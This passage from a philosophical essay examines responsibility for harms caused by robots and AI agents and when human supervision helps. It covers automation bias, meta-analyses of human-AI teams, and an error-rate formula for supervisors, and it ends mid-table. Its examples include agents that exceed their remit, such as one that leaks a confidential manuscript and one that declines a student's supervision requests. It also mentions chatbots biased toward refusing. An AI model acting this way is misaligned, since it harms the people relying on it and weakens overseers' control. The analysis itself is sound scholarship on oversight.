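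Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, explain why dependence on designers might matter more than dependence on parents. They use the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on an agent's history. If a surgeon secretly implants in a man a strong desire to steal and the belief that stealing is admirable, the man may steal deliberately, but most people would blame the surgeon. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering undermines a robot's responsibility in a similar way, even if the robot has every capacity that moral agency requires. They also argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible, and that a team of people and robots cannot be a responsible agent in its own right.

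Hakli and Mäkelä have to distinguish engineering from upbringing. Parents also give children values before the children can evaluate them. The usual answer is that children gradually become able to examine these values and reject some, which the surgeon's victim never had a chance to do. But a learning system might also revise what its designers gave it. Hakli and Mäkelä would then need to show that the system's revisions are still the designers' work in a way that an adult's revisions are not her parents' work. If they can, no machine will ever be responsible, however good its judgment.

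Daniel Tigard thinks machines could be responsible in some ways but not others. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that Tigard distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which are attributability (about an agent's character), accountability (about its regard for others) and answerability (about its judgments). For example, an engineer might ask what the lifting robot had taken Tom's movement to mean and get a useful answer, though it would make no sense to resent the robot for not caring about him.

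Gogoshin goes further and argues that a robot that reliably follows moral rules would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. On this view, blame and praise mostly train people to behave well and do not show whether those people act for moral reasons. If people don't have to meet a higher standard, it would be unfair to demand it of robots. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a useful military robot should be able to understand when people blame it and respond appropriately, because it will sometimes make mistakes.

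It would be useful if the lifting robot changed its grip when a nurse told it that it had hurt Tom. But Tom may also want a meaningful apology, money for treatment, and an explanation of why the home trusted the robot with his arms. The robot did not choose to be there and has no money to pay him. So even if the robot is responsible in one of Tigard's senses, a person or an institution still needs to answer to Tom.

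### Delegation and strict moral answerability

Porter accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when a system causes harm, but she denies that this creates a gap because she sees using a system as delegation. She relies on T. M. Scanlon's distinction between blameworthiness and attributability, which here means that a harm belongs to someone in a way that allows others to judge them morally. Tom's injury is attributable to the manager and to the people who designed and approved the robot, because they gave up control by choosing to delegate.

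Porter also sets a low threshold for blame. Even people who carefully estimated how likely and how severe an injury would be can be blameworthy if they never considered moral values in assessing the risk. Their purpose matters too. The manager in her example bought the robots to help the residents and spare the staff exhausting work, which seems a good enough reason. Buying them so that he could leave one nurse in charge of sixty people at night would be a much less convincing one.

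People already trace responsibility back to an earlier choice in other cases. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time he hits someone, but he could have stopped drinking after the first glass. But he was at fault when he chose to drink and drive, while Tom's care home may have made a reasonable choice. So the comparison does not by itself show why people should be responsible for harm that follows from a choice they were right to make.

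*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies Maximilian Kiener's account of strict moral answerability to an agent that manages the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. Over time, the agent declines so many meetings that one of her students no longer gets any supervision. On this account, she is answerable to the student, meaning that the student has the standing to demand her reasons, but she is not necessarily to blame. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent was right to prioritize urgent commitments. Or she might admit that her instructions should have treated supervision differently, but offer the excuse that she could not reasonably have known this. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed.

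The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come at the moment of action, when someone can notice and respond to a reason, or earlier, when they can take precautions against that type of harm. Taking precautions is itself a response to the reasons against causing harm. If the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have predicted, the group leader had no chance to stop that particular message, but she had many chances to protect confidential work. She is therefore answerable even if her precautions were excellent. This is why Kiener calls answerability "strict", a word lawyers use for offences that require neither intention nor negligence.

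This seems right, mainly because answerability requires so little. It would be unfair to resent the care home's manager if he had done everything he should, but we could still fairly expect him to visit Tom, explain what happened and show him how the home had checked the robot. A manager who said "it wasn't my fault" and refused to discuss it would be doing something wrong, even if what he said was true.

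Strict answerability also leaves some things out because it requires so little. Tom may get a full explanation and still have to pay for his own physiotherapy, since Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. The account also doesn't identify anyone to blame. If everyone involved acted well, there is no culprit, and blaming someone would be unjust, though anyone who thinks every serious harm needs a culprit will say that the gap remains.

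Several people can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. If the group leader's instructions were clear but the agent's software failed to follow them, the provider has to answer for the software, and the group leader may still have to answer for using it. Kiener's appeal to earlier opportunities to take precautions also gives some protection to people with little power. A care assistant who had no say in choosing, testing or setting up the robot had few such opportunities, so it would be wrong to make her answer for the whole accident just because she was present.

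### Whether answering requires approving each act

Even if someone must always be able to answer for a system's decisions, it does not follow that someone must approve each one. MacIntosh, who defends some uses of weapons that select targets after launch, describes the opposing view that a human should exercise judgment at every point, especially just before the weapon kills someone, because this is the last chance to reconsider. On this view, leaving that decision to the weapon abdicates responsibility. But the last chance matters because someone might use it to prevent a mistake. A commander who gave it up might have acted wrongly, but he would still be answerable for that choice.

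Employers often answer for decisions they neither approved nor watched being made. If a delivery driver misjudges a turn and knocks down a garden wall, the wall's owner can complain to the company, even though no manager approved the turn or saw it happen. She can ask whether the company trained the driver, whether it knew about earlier accidents and whether its schedule forced him to hurry. Baum and colleagues note a similar pattern in management theory, where a manager sets goals and limits in advance and assesses the results afterwards, without intervening in the work.

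But the driver is a moral agent. He could have noticed a child behind the lorry and stopped because he cared about her, and he can answer for himself. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Such a conversation might not change how an AI agent behaves. A critic can therefore say that an employer may supervise an employee less closely only because the employee can act for reasons and answer for them, abilities the machine lacks.

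A dog is not a moral agent, yet its owner may let it run in a field without approving everything it does. If it bites a walker, the owner has to answer for the bite, and the walker will want to know whether the dog had bitten anyone before and why it was off the lead. If the dog is aggressive, the owner should keep it on a lead or muzzle it. These precautions limit what the dog can do, but she does not decide when it barks or which way it turns. So a person can be answerable for something that is not a moral agent without approving its individual acts.

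The critic's best reply is that a functionally moral system may combine the wide powers of an employee with a dog's lack of full moral agency. Nobody lets a dog decide which patients see a doctor first, so this combination justifies stricter precautions than either comparison suggests. A hospital might have to test the system on many more cases than it would give a new nurse, restrict it to patients who are not in immediate danger, and let any member of staff overrule it. If approval of each decision were the only way to prevent deaths, the hospital would have to require that too. But the reason would then be that approval saves lives, which depends on how well supervisors perform.

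*A case for “killer robots”* quotes a similar proposal by Burri, who argued in 2018 that armed robots do not need to be sophisticated moral deliberators. It is enough that a conscientious commander deploys them only where they can identify sufficient conditions for permissible harm. This might be possible in a stretch of open sea where every approaching object is a missile. It would be much harder in a town, and even at sea the commander would have to consider whether a fishing boat might drift in. The commander must exercise a great deal of moral judgment under this proposal, but she does so when she chooses where and when to use the robots.

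Online platforms have faced the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which an Italian court convicted three Google executives of violating data protection law after students uploaded a YouTube video of themselves assaulting a disabled person. The judge held that Google had not taken adequate precautions or properly informed the students of their obligations, though an appeal court later acquitted the executives. Critics of the conviction said a platform could not realistically approve every upload, while supporters thought it immoral to exempt a company from liability for harm caused by its profitable business. Nobody can watch every video before it appears, but a company can still answer for how it warns its users and how quickly it removes a video after a complaint.

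Requiring a person to approve a program's decisions can even worsen the explanations people get for them. If a man dies after a long wait in the emergency department, his widow will want to know why he was ranked so low. A nurse who approved the program's ranking at three in the morning may be able to say only that it looked normal. The person who chose the program could explain what it takes into account, how the hospital tested it and what the hospital has changed since the death. But the hospital might be tempted to have the nurse answer the widow instead, because the nurse's name is on the decision.

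One argument about answering for decisions does support having a human make each one. Sharkey reports the view of Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, that people have a right to have other people make life-and-death decisions about them. She extends the demand for human control to decisions that restrict people's freedom, such as a robot teacher's decision to restrain a child. One defence of such a right is that people should be able to plead their case before a decision takes effect. For example, a prisoner who asks for parole wants to speak to someone whose mind he might change. If a machine refuses him and an official explains the refusal a month later, he has received an answer but lost the chance to persuade anyone.

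The right to be heard applies mainly to serious decisions about particular people, when there is time to listen to them. An official who merely confirms the machine's refusal, without reading the prisoner's letter, has not heard him either. In the emergency department, the right might take a different form. Most patients don't need a nurse to approve their place in the queue, but a woman whose chest pain has worsened should be able to ask for a nurse who can move her to the front.

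## Whether a human supervisor supplies what the system lacks

The critics' fourth premise is that a human supervisor has what the system lacks and can apply it to the system's decisions. It is easy to accept that people have these abilities. A nurse can pity a patient, guess that he is playing down his pain because his son is listening, and explain herself to the family afterwards. *Better together*, an article about human oversight under the European Union's AI Act, finds similar hopes in the literature, where writers expect people to reduce bias and error, be legally accountable, and bring in empathy and context. It is harder to show that a supervisor can apply these abilities to the system's decisions, because that depends on what the nurse does when a program has already ranked the patients and she has to decide whether to change the order.

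### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information that the system didn't have or didn't interpret correctly. If the nurse sees only the program's ranking and its list of symptoms, she has no more information about the patients than the program has. She might notice that a woman is frightened of the man beside her, but only if she looks up from the screen. The owner of the mail agent is better placed to supervise it, because she remembers why her sister moved.

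The supervisor also needs enough time to check each proposal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 proposals from a system each day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each, which is enough to read a proposal but rarely enough to find out whether it is based on a mistake.

Authority requires more than a button that overrules the system. If the hospital makes the nurse justify every change in writing but never asks her to justify agreeing, she will probably agree more often than she should. Her attention depends partly on her and partly on the work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists self-control and a willingness to take on the role among the qualities of an effective overseer. But even a conscientious nurse will find it hard to stay alert if the program is right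 49 times out of 50.

According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink uses a similar list (authority, comprehension and working environment) to interpret Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Schwemer and Koivisto complain in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities", since people are supposed to monitor a system, interpret it, detect its failures and decide when to stop it.

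Supervisors of agents have more trouble getting the information they need, because a problem may not be visible in any one decision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. A manager approving each discount might have found every one reasonable, and would have needed the month's accounts to see the problem.

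### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite having evidence that it is wrong. Green (2021) reviewed evidence of both, including among experts, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. London police officers assigned to check matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

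People also reject good advice. American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and Green reports that this has raised detention rates in several places. Judges have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Supervisors therefore need to know which outputs to doubt, rather than simply doubt more of them, and most of the studies Green cites found that people are bad at judging this. One study did find that staff at a child-protection agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

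The most direct evidence about moral judgment comes from simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Deciding whether to detain someone before trial requires a prediction about what he will do and a moral judgment about how much risk justifies locking him up. A risk score should inform only the prediction. In several experiments, however, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, and Green says that people typically don't notice such a change in themselves. This is a serious problem for premise 4, because the judge is there to contribute her own sense of what matters, and the system may have already altered it.

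Most of this evidence concerns older systems that produced a score or a match. A language model can answer questions and give reasons against its own recommendation, which might make checking easier, but it can also produce a fluent defence of a bad recommendation.

### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, so most resembled having a human in the loop.

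Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and by 0.27 in tasks where people had to choose among fixed options.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the system, by 0.54 standard deviations. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design and a system that was right 73% of the time in each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, which was worse than the system alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%, which was better than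 either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

Newer systems have not changed the general pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The human checks on the agents' work were small and the studies varied a great deal, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures. That direction matches the earlier analysis, although the two share hardly any studies.

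The bird results give some support to the case for supervision. The evidence suggests that adding a person should help if people are better than machines at moral judgment. But whether they are better may vary from one kind of decision to another, as it did between birds and hotel reviews, and few of these tasks had much to do with ethics. A nurse who is worse than the program overall but better in unusual cases could also improve the results by intervening only in those cases, but the people in the hotel experiment evidently intervened in too many of the wrong ones.

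Dividing the work between people and AI might help more than having people check the AI's work. In the 2026 analysis, the combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the finding is exploratory and may not be causal. In the emergency department, the program could estimate each patient's medical risk while the nurse finds out who is frightened, confused or alone. She would then collect facts the program doesn't have instead of guessing whether its estimate is right.

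### How a supervisor can add errors

A supervisor can add errors as well as correct them, so her effect depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that the program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. A nurse reviews them all and corrects half of the errors, but she also overrides some correct decisions.

| | No supervisor | Wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions | Wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct decisions |
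|---|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that remain | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the nurse adds | 0 | 294 | 49 |
| Total | 200 (2%) | 394 (3.94%) | 149 (1.49%) |

If a program decides correctly 98% of the time, a nurse who catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.9%. She adds more errors than she removes because the program makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one.

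To generalise, let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The error rate with her is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and without her it is e. She lowers the error rate only if the errors she removes, ec, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − e)w. In other words,

w < ec / (1 − e)

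With a 2% error rate and half of the errors caught, she improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrides less than about 1.02% of the correct decisions. Even if she caught every error, the limit would be only 2.04%, so a supervisor who wrongly overrides 3% will always make this system less accurate. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2% and she still catches half, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A more accurate system therefore needs a supervisor who makes fewer wrong overrides, but it also gives her fewer errors to keep her alert.

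This counts all errors equally, which no hospital should do. The nurse who adds 294 errors and removes 100 still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 2.94 times as harmful as the ones she adds. That could easily be true if she moves people with heart attacks up from the back of the queue and makes people with sprained wrists wait another twenty minutes. Her review could also lower the number of errors and still leave patients worse off overall. This could happen if she wrongly overrides only 0.5%, but the errors she corrects are trivial and the ones she adds include women whose chest pain she mistakes for anxiety.

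For many moral decisions, nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence because people disagree about which decisions are errors. But the claim that a supervisor improves a system's moral decisions implies that the errors she corrects outweigh the ones she introduces, once both are weighted by seriousness. Supporting that claim requires some evidence about her wrong overrides as well as the errors she catches.

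### Moral deference

Suppose the program puts a quiet teenager ahead of a man groaning in pain. The nurse can't see why, but she confirms the order because the program is usually right. This is moral deference, which means accepting a moral verdict on someone else's authority without understanding the reasons for it.

If the program's record is much better than the supervisor's, deferring to it may be the best thing she can do for the patients. But the decision then takes effect just as it would have without her. If the critics are right that the program's verdict lacked understanding or concern, her approval does not supply them, because she has not considered the needs of the girl or the man.

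If the nurse saw that the girl's headache and stiff neck suggested meningitis, she could tell the man why he had to wait. She could also move the girl down the queue if a doctor ruled meningitis out, and recognise a similar case the next day even if the program missed it. A nurse who merely defers to the program can do none of this, although the record of her decision looks the same.

Explanations from the system don't reliably produce understanding. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendation even when it was wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and systems performed together, while the 2026 one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These results are compatible, because an explanation might improve people's decisions just by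 persuading them to defer to a system that decides better than they do.

A good explanation can still help the nurse judge for herself, even if it doesn't describe what caused the program's ranking. A stiff neck and a headache are reasons to see the girl quickly, whatever happened inside the program, but the nurse has to check that the girl has a stiff neck.

The department head might still have good moral reasons for telling nurses to follow the program, like the ward manager with her visiting policy. But nurses who follow this instruction do not supply the judgment the program lacks at the bedside, and the hospital shouldn't claim that they do.

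### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Premise 4 also depends on the human being in a fit state to use her judgment. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, doubted that soldiers are, which is partly why he expected robots to behave better in war. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, whereas a soldier who waits may die. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and need not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects. Arkin also thought that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their misconduct, and that its presence might make them behave better.

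Docherty's objection that robots lack compassion applies here too. Arkin can reply that rage leads soldiers to fire when the rules forbid it, so the question is whether compassion or rage affects soldiers more often. Another objection is that Arkin compares real soldiers with robots nobody has built. A robot that never panics is still dangerous if it can't tell a shepherd with a stick from a man with a rifle. Robots that share software also share its faults, so they could all make on the same day a mistake that one frightened soldier might make once. Unlike a soldier, a robot under the ethical governor could not refuse an immoral command.

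A supervisor might not make a robot behave worse, even if Arkin is right about soldiers under fire. If she works at a desk far away, she is in no danger and has less reason to be afraid or vengeful. But she may see only what the robot's cameras send her, and so lack a soldier's knowledge of the place. An army could let her stop an attack but not order one. Her mistakes would then spare people who were legitimate targets. That is usually better than killing people who weren't, but soldiers whom the robot was defending could die as a result.

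### False security and the liability sponge

A rule that requires human supervision may do harm if supervisors often fail to supply what the system lacks. Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on the supervision of government algorithms, and argues that such rules can legitimise flawed systems. A legislature or court worried that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair requires human judgment, then allows the algorithm because of that check, without evidence that the check works.

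One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with errors and bias. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the lower court said it would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

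That is a little unfair to the court, because a score can inform decisions in general without having changed this one. Green's empirical point is stronger. If judges can't tell how far a score has influenced them, a defendant gets little protection from their discretion or from their assurance that the score made no difference.

Green concludes that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This seems right when nobody can predict which decisions will be wrong, but less convincing when the failures are easy to recognise. A program that handles adults well but has never been tested on babies may be usable if a nurse decides about every baby. Green's criticism also applies only to human judgment of individual decisions, not to supervision by institutions. He proposes that agencies publish evidence for any human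 check they rely on and obtain public approval before they use the algorithm.

Rules of this kind can also put the blame on the wrong person. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who on television called the failure "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may well have been careless, but they hadn't chosen to use a system with that error rate.

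Lawyers have several names for a person in this position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", which compares the person to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. She absorbs responsibility for a failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it. The Harvard JOLT Digest calls the human a "liability sponge" for the system's defects. It adds that people can blame her for ignoring the system if she overrules it and for enforcing its bias if she follows it. Fink has the same worry about civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. According to Leiden University, Fink says this sets the human up for failure.

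Making the system safer can make the supervisor's position worse. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the example of a drone that hands control to a person when it is about to crash. Engineers could block the most dangerous controls. This would probably save lives, but it would also weaken the connection between what she does and what happens, and in an extreme case she would be there only to take the blame. If blocking the controls prevents crashes, it would be wrong to unblock them just to make her more responsible. It would be better to stop treating her as the main person responsible and to hold the engineers accountable for the limits they chose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar recommendation to lawmakers, because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail in ways that the human can't control.

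A supervisor can still be to blame. A nurse who had ten minutes, a clear view of the patient and the power to move him, but chose to read her phone, has no excuse. A supervisor is a "liability sponge" only when the job makes good supervision impossible or very unlikely.

Fink thinks people can be more useful by listening to those a decision affects than by double-checking the system's accuracy. An official who hears that a man missed his tax deadline because he was in hospital learns a fact that may appear nowhere in the system. The official can supply this missing fact without being better than the system at calculating tax.

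### Whether training would help

Defenders of supervision can reply, and they are partly right, that the evidence describes people with poor training and badly designed jobs. Green accepts that training reduces some aspects of automation bias, although studies have found that it doesn't eliminate the bias. He also mentions a promising change to the task, in which people record their own preliminary decision before they see the system's. The nurse would rank the patients first, then see where the program disagreed. She could still give way too easily, but she would have her own judgment to compare with the program's. However, the program would no longer save her much time.

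A supervisor might also need moral training. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes exercises that borrow from the way early monastic communities made decisions together. Each participant considers an AI application alone and writes a short recommendation for dealing with its risks. The participants then sit in a circle and read their recommendations aloud without comment, while the others take notes. Each person picks out someone else's recommendation that seems especially relevant. The exercises aim to develop attention, practical wisdom and the habit of listening, without teaching a set of correct answers.

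They ran three pilot studies in 2024. Thirteen employees of an Italian digital services company spent half a day on an exercise about an AI assistant that the company was already testing. Twenty people at a research workshop and fifteen university students did 90-minute versions about AI tutors. On average, the employees rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness, and the company used a report of the results in developing the assistant. The researchers at the workshop were attentive too, but tended to write stock phrases from AI ethics, including "human in the loop".

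These are encouraging signs that people will take such exercises seriously, but they don't show that the participants became better supervisors. No participant was asked to supervise a system, compared with people who had not done the exercises, or tested again later. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on people is hard to measure. The exercises also practised a different skill from the nurse's. Participants had time to think about what might go wrong with an application, and heard what a dozen other people had noticed. That seems good preparation for setting a system's limits before anyone uses it, but the nurse has to notice, alone and at three in the morning, that the program has made a mistake about her patient.

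A hospital could test whether training helps with that by adding invented patients to practice sessions, some ranked correctly and some ranked with a serious moral or medical mistake. It could then compare nurses who had and had not done the exercises, but it would have to count both the mistakes they caught and the correct rankings they wrongly changed. If the trained nurses caught more mistakes only because they overrode everything more often, the training would have increased their confidence without improving their judgment.

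## Kinds of supervision and when each is called for

The nurse who checks the emergency department's program at three in the morning has a job that few people could do well. Under other arrangements, she might instead watch for trouble, answer the program's questions or help write its rules. The hospital could also decide not to use the program, and then nobody would need to supervise it.

### Keeping machines out of moral situations

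In 2017 Sharkey described two responses to the limited moral abilities of robots. Engineers could keep trying to build ethical robots, or people could stop giving robots roles that require moral competence. She accepted that the first would teach people something about ethics, but thought the second was more responsible because no robot came close to having that competence.

For Sharkey, a situation demands moral competence when it has no single correct answer and the decision depends on understanding the people involved. A cash machine doesn't need moral competence, because there is no doubt about how much money it should pay out. Neither does an autopilot, which has to interpret its physical surroundings but not a social situation. A robot teacher does need it to decide whether to restrict what a child is doing, as does a robot barman deciding whether a customer has had enough to drink.

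Wallach suggested that engineers would discover the limits of such machines by testing them. Sharkey replied that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to find out that doing so is bad for them. She is surely right about the nanny, but some limits are harder to predict. Few people would have guessed that chatbots giving moral advice would be biased towards answering "no".

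A machine can also work in a moral situation without having a moral role. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when the caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but the operator makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think people should make machines safe in the usual ways, by adding safety features and restricting where they are used, just as people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can study these robots before the public encounters them.

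*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects individual replies from several machine ethicists. Fabio Fossa objected that Corti isn't autonomous, so it doesn't show that autonomous machines can avoid moral roles. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task hands the moral part to the machine too. Michael and Susan Anderson agreed that humans should sometimes stay in the loop, for instance when people disagree about the ethics. Winfield called the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop explicitly ethical machines commercially.

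Winfield's reason is weaker now that companies sell language-model agents, but a moratorium limited to robots advertised as having moral skills would miss most of these agents anyway. For example, a violent brother could write to a mail agent that was never sold as a moral reasoner. Erica Neely made the related point in the 2019 reply that general-purpose machines will end up in many kinds of situations, some of them moral.

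Keeping machines out of situations that call for ethical decisions works best when the machine has a single purpose and someone controls the place where it operates. The main drawback is losing whatever good the machine would have done. Adam Poulsen points to the worldwide shortage of carers, and an old man who can't get out of bed may prefer a clumsy robot to nobody. Poulsen proposes a compromise in which a machine makes ethical decisions only in situations its designers have chosen, and safety overrides those decisions. His example is a robotic wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering but locks the controls if he is about to hit someone.

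### Approving decisions and watching the system

Requiring approval for each decision works best when the decisions are few, serious and hard to undo, and the approver has time to consider them and information the system lacks. All these conditions hold when the mail agent needs its owner's approval to give out her sister's address. The main drawback is that approval takes attention, and people who have to approve hundreds of mostly correct decisions tend to approve the wrong ones too.

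Monitoring with the power to stop works best when trouble is visible before it becomes serious and stopping is safe. If a porter sees a delivery robot heading for the wrong ward and halts it, the worst result is probably a late delivery. But a patient may fall if a nurse halts a lifting robot while he is halfway out of his chair.

Its main drawback is that someone has to keep watching, which people do badly. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Ben Byford, in the 2019 reply, cites research suggesting it is too optimistic to expect people to stay alert while a car drives itself. He concludes that it may be safer never to return control to them at short notice.

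### Referring hard cases to a person

A system that decides easy cases and refers hard ones to a supervisor would let the supervisor concentrate on a few decisions. Allen, Wallach and Smit asked whether such a system would be autonomous enough for its job. Fossa raises the same doubt about machines that stop whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation. He thinks they would not function autonomously and would be less appealing.

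Referring hard cases to a person works best when they are few and can wait. If a mail agent refers 36 of the 1,000 messages it receives in a week, it still saves its owner most of the work, and few correspondents will mind waiting until the evening for a reply. A car that refers emergencies to its passenger is much less useful, because the emergency will be over before the passenger can respond.

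A more serious difficulty is that the system must recognise which cases are hard. Suppose ten of the 1,000 messages are hard, and the agent recognises six of them but also refers 30 easy ones. The owner reads 36 messages carefully but never sees the other four hard ones, which could include the brother's request.

Rules can make the agent less dependent on its own sensitivity. It could refer every request for an address to its owner, although the owner would then have to deal with every courier as well. It could also refer messages when it is uncertain, but this won't help when it is confident and wrong.

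The owner can check for missed cases by reading a random sample of the messages the agent didn't refer. With these figures, a sample of 50 from the remaining 964 has about a one in five chance of including a missed hard case. Over ten similar weeks, her chance of finding at least one is nearly nine in ten. She would probably discover the problem and could then add a rule, but perhaps not in time to protect her sister.

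### Tracking and tracing

A nurse can approve every decision a program makes without really controlling it, and a ward manager can control visiting hours even when she is asleep. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to capture this difference with two conditions for meaningful human control, and Baum and colleagues adopt both.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, meaning it would behave differently if those reasons were different. One way to test tracking is to change the old thread in the mailbox and see whether the agent then sends the address.

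The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. A nurse who confirms rankings she can't assess doesn't meet this condition, but the doctor who tested the program and chose where to use it might.

Whether a system tracks human reasons depends on which reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal reasons, which are broader plans, values and commitments. A self-driving car could slow down for every pedestrian but take an icy mountain road because it was quicker, even though its owner cared more about getting home safely. It would track her proximal reasons but not her distal ones.

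Herman Veluwenkamp adds that a system should track good reasons for an action, whether or not they motivate the person in charge. Otherwise, the company that promised its clients that patients would take 98% of their tablets could claim meaningful control of its care robots just because the robots pursued that target. This requirement improves the standard but makes it harder to apply, because people disagree about which reasons are good.

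The conditions for meaningful human control don't specify who should do what, or when. A hospital could meet them through approval, monitoring or referral, but using all three wouldn't guarantee that it met them.

### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight as a way to make agents track distal reasons. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account, in which the supervisor of an automated process plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is to monitor without losing the benefit of automation, so more of the supervisor's work should come before and after the machine acts.

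The supervisor does the earlier part of supervision by writing a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. Much of this comes from the supervisor's existing roles. Someone who leads a research group, for example, has duties to her students and must keep unpublished work confidential, whether or not she has written this down.

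The agenda is a set of reasons with exceptions, because a complete list of rules is impossible. For instance, the agent may normally decline interviews with journalists, but not if the journalist is one of the leader's long-standing collaborators.

Supervision has three phases. In the specification phase, the leader writes the agenda and may try it on simulated messages. In the runtime phase, the agent acts and refers cases to her as the agenda requires. In the inspection phase, she compares the agent's actions with the agenda, listens to people the agent affected and revises the agenda for the next round.

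Baum and colleagues' main example is the Secretary Agent, which handles dozens of items an hour and declines too many of a student's requests for supervision. Students tend to ask at short notice, when the leader already has other commitments, so each refusal looks reasonable. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each with a plausible reason to see it, until the confidential work spreads much further than the leader would want. The table shows what might happen under each arrangement if the agent handles 40 items an hour and the leader needs a minute to check each one.

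| | Approval of each action | Monitoring with power to stop | Anticipatory oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
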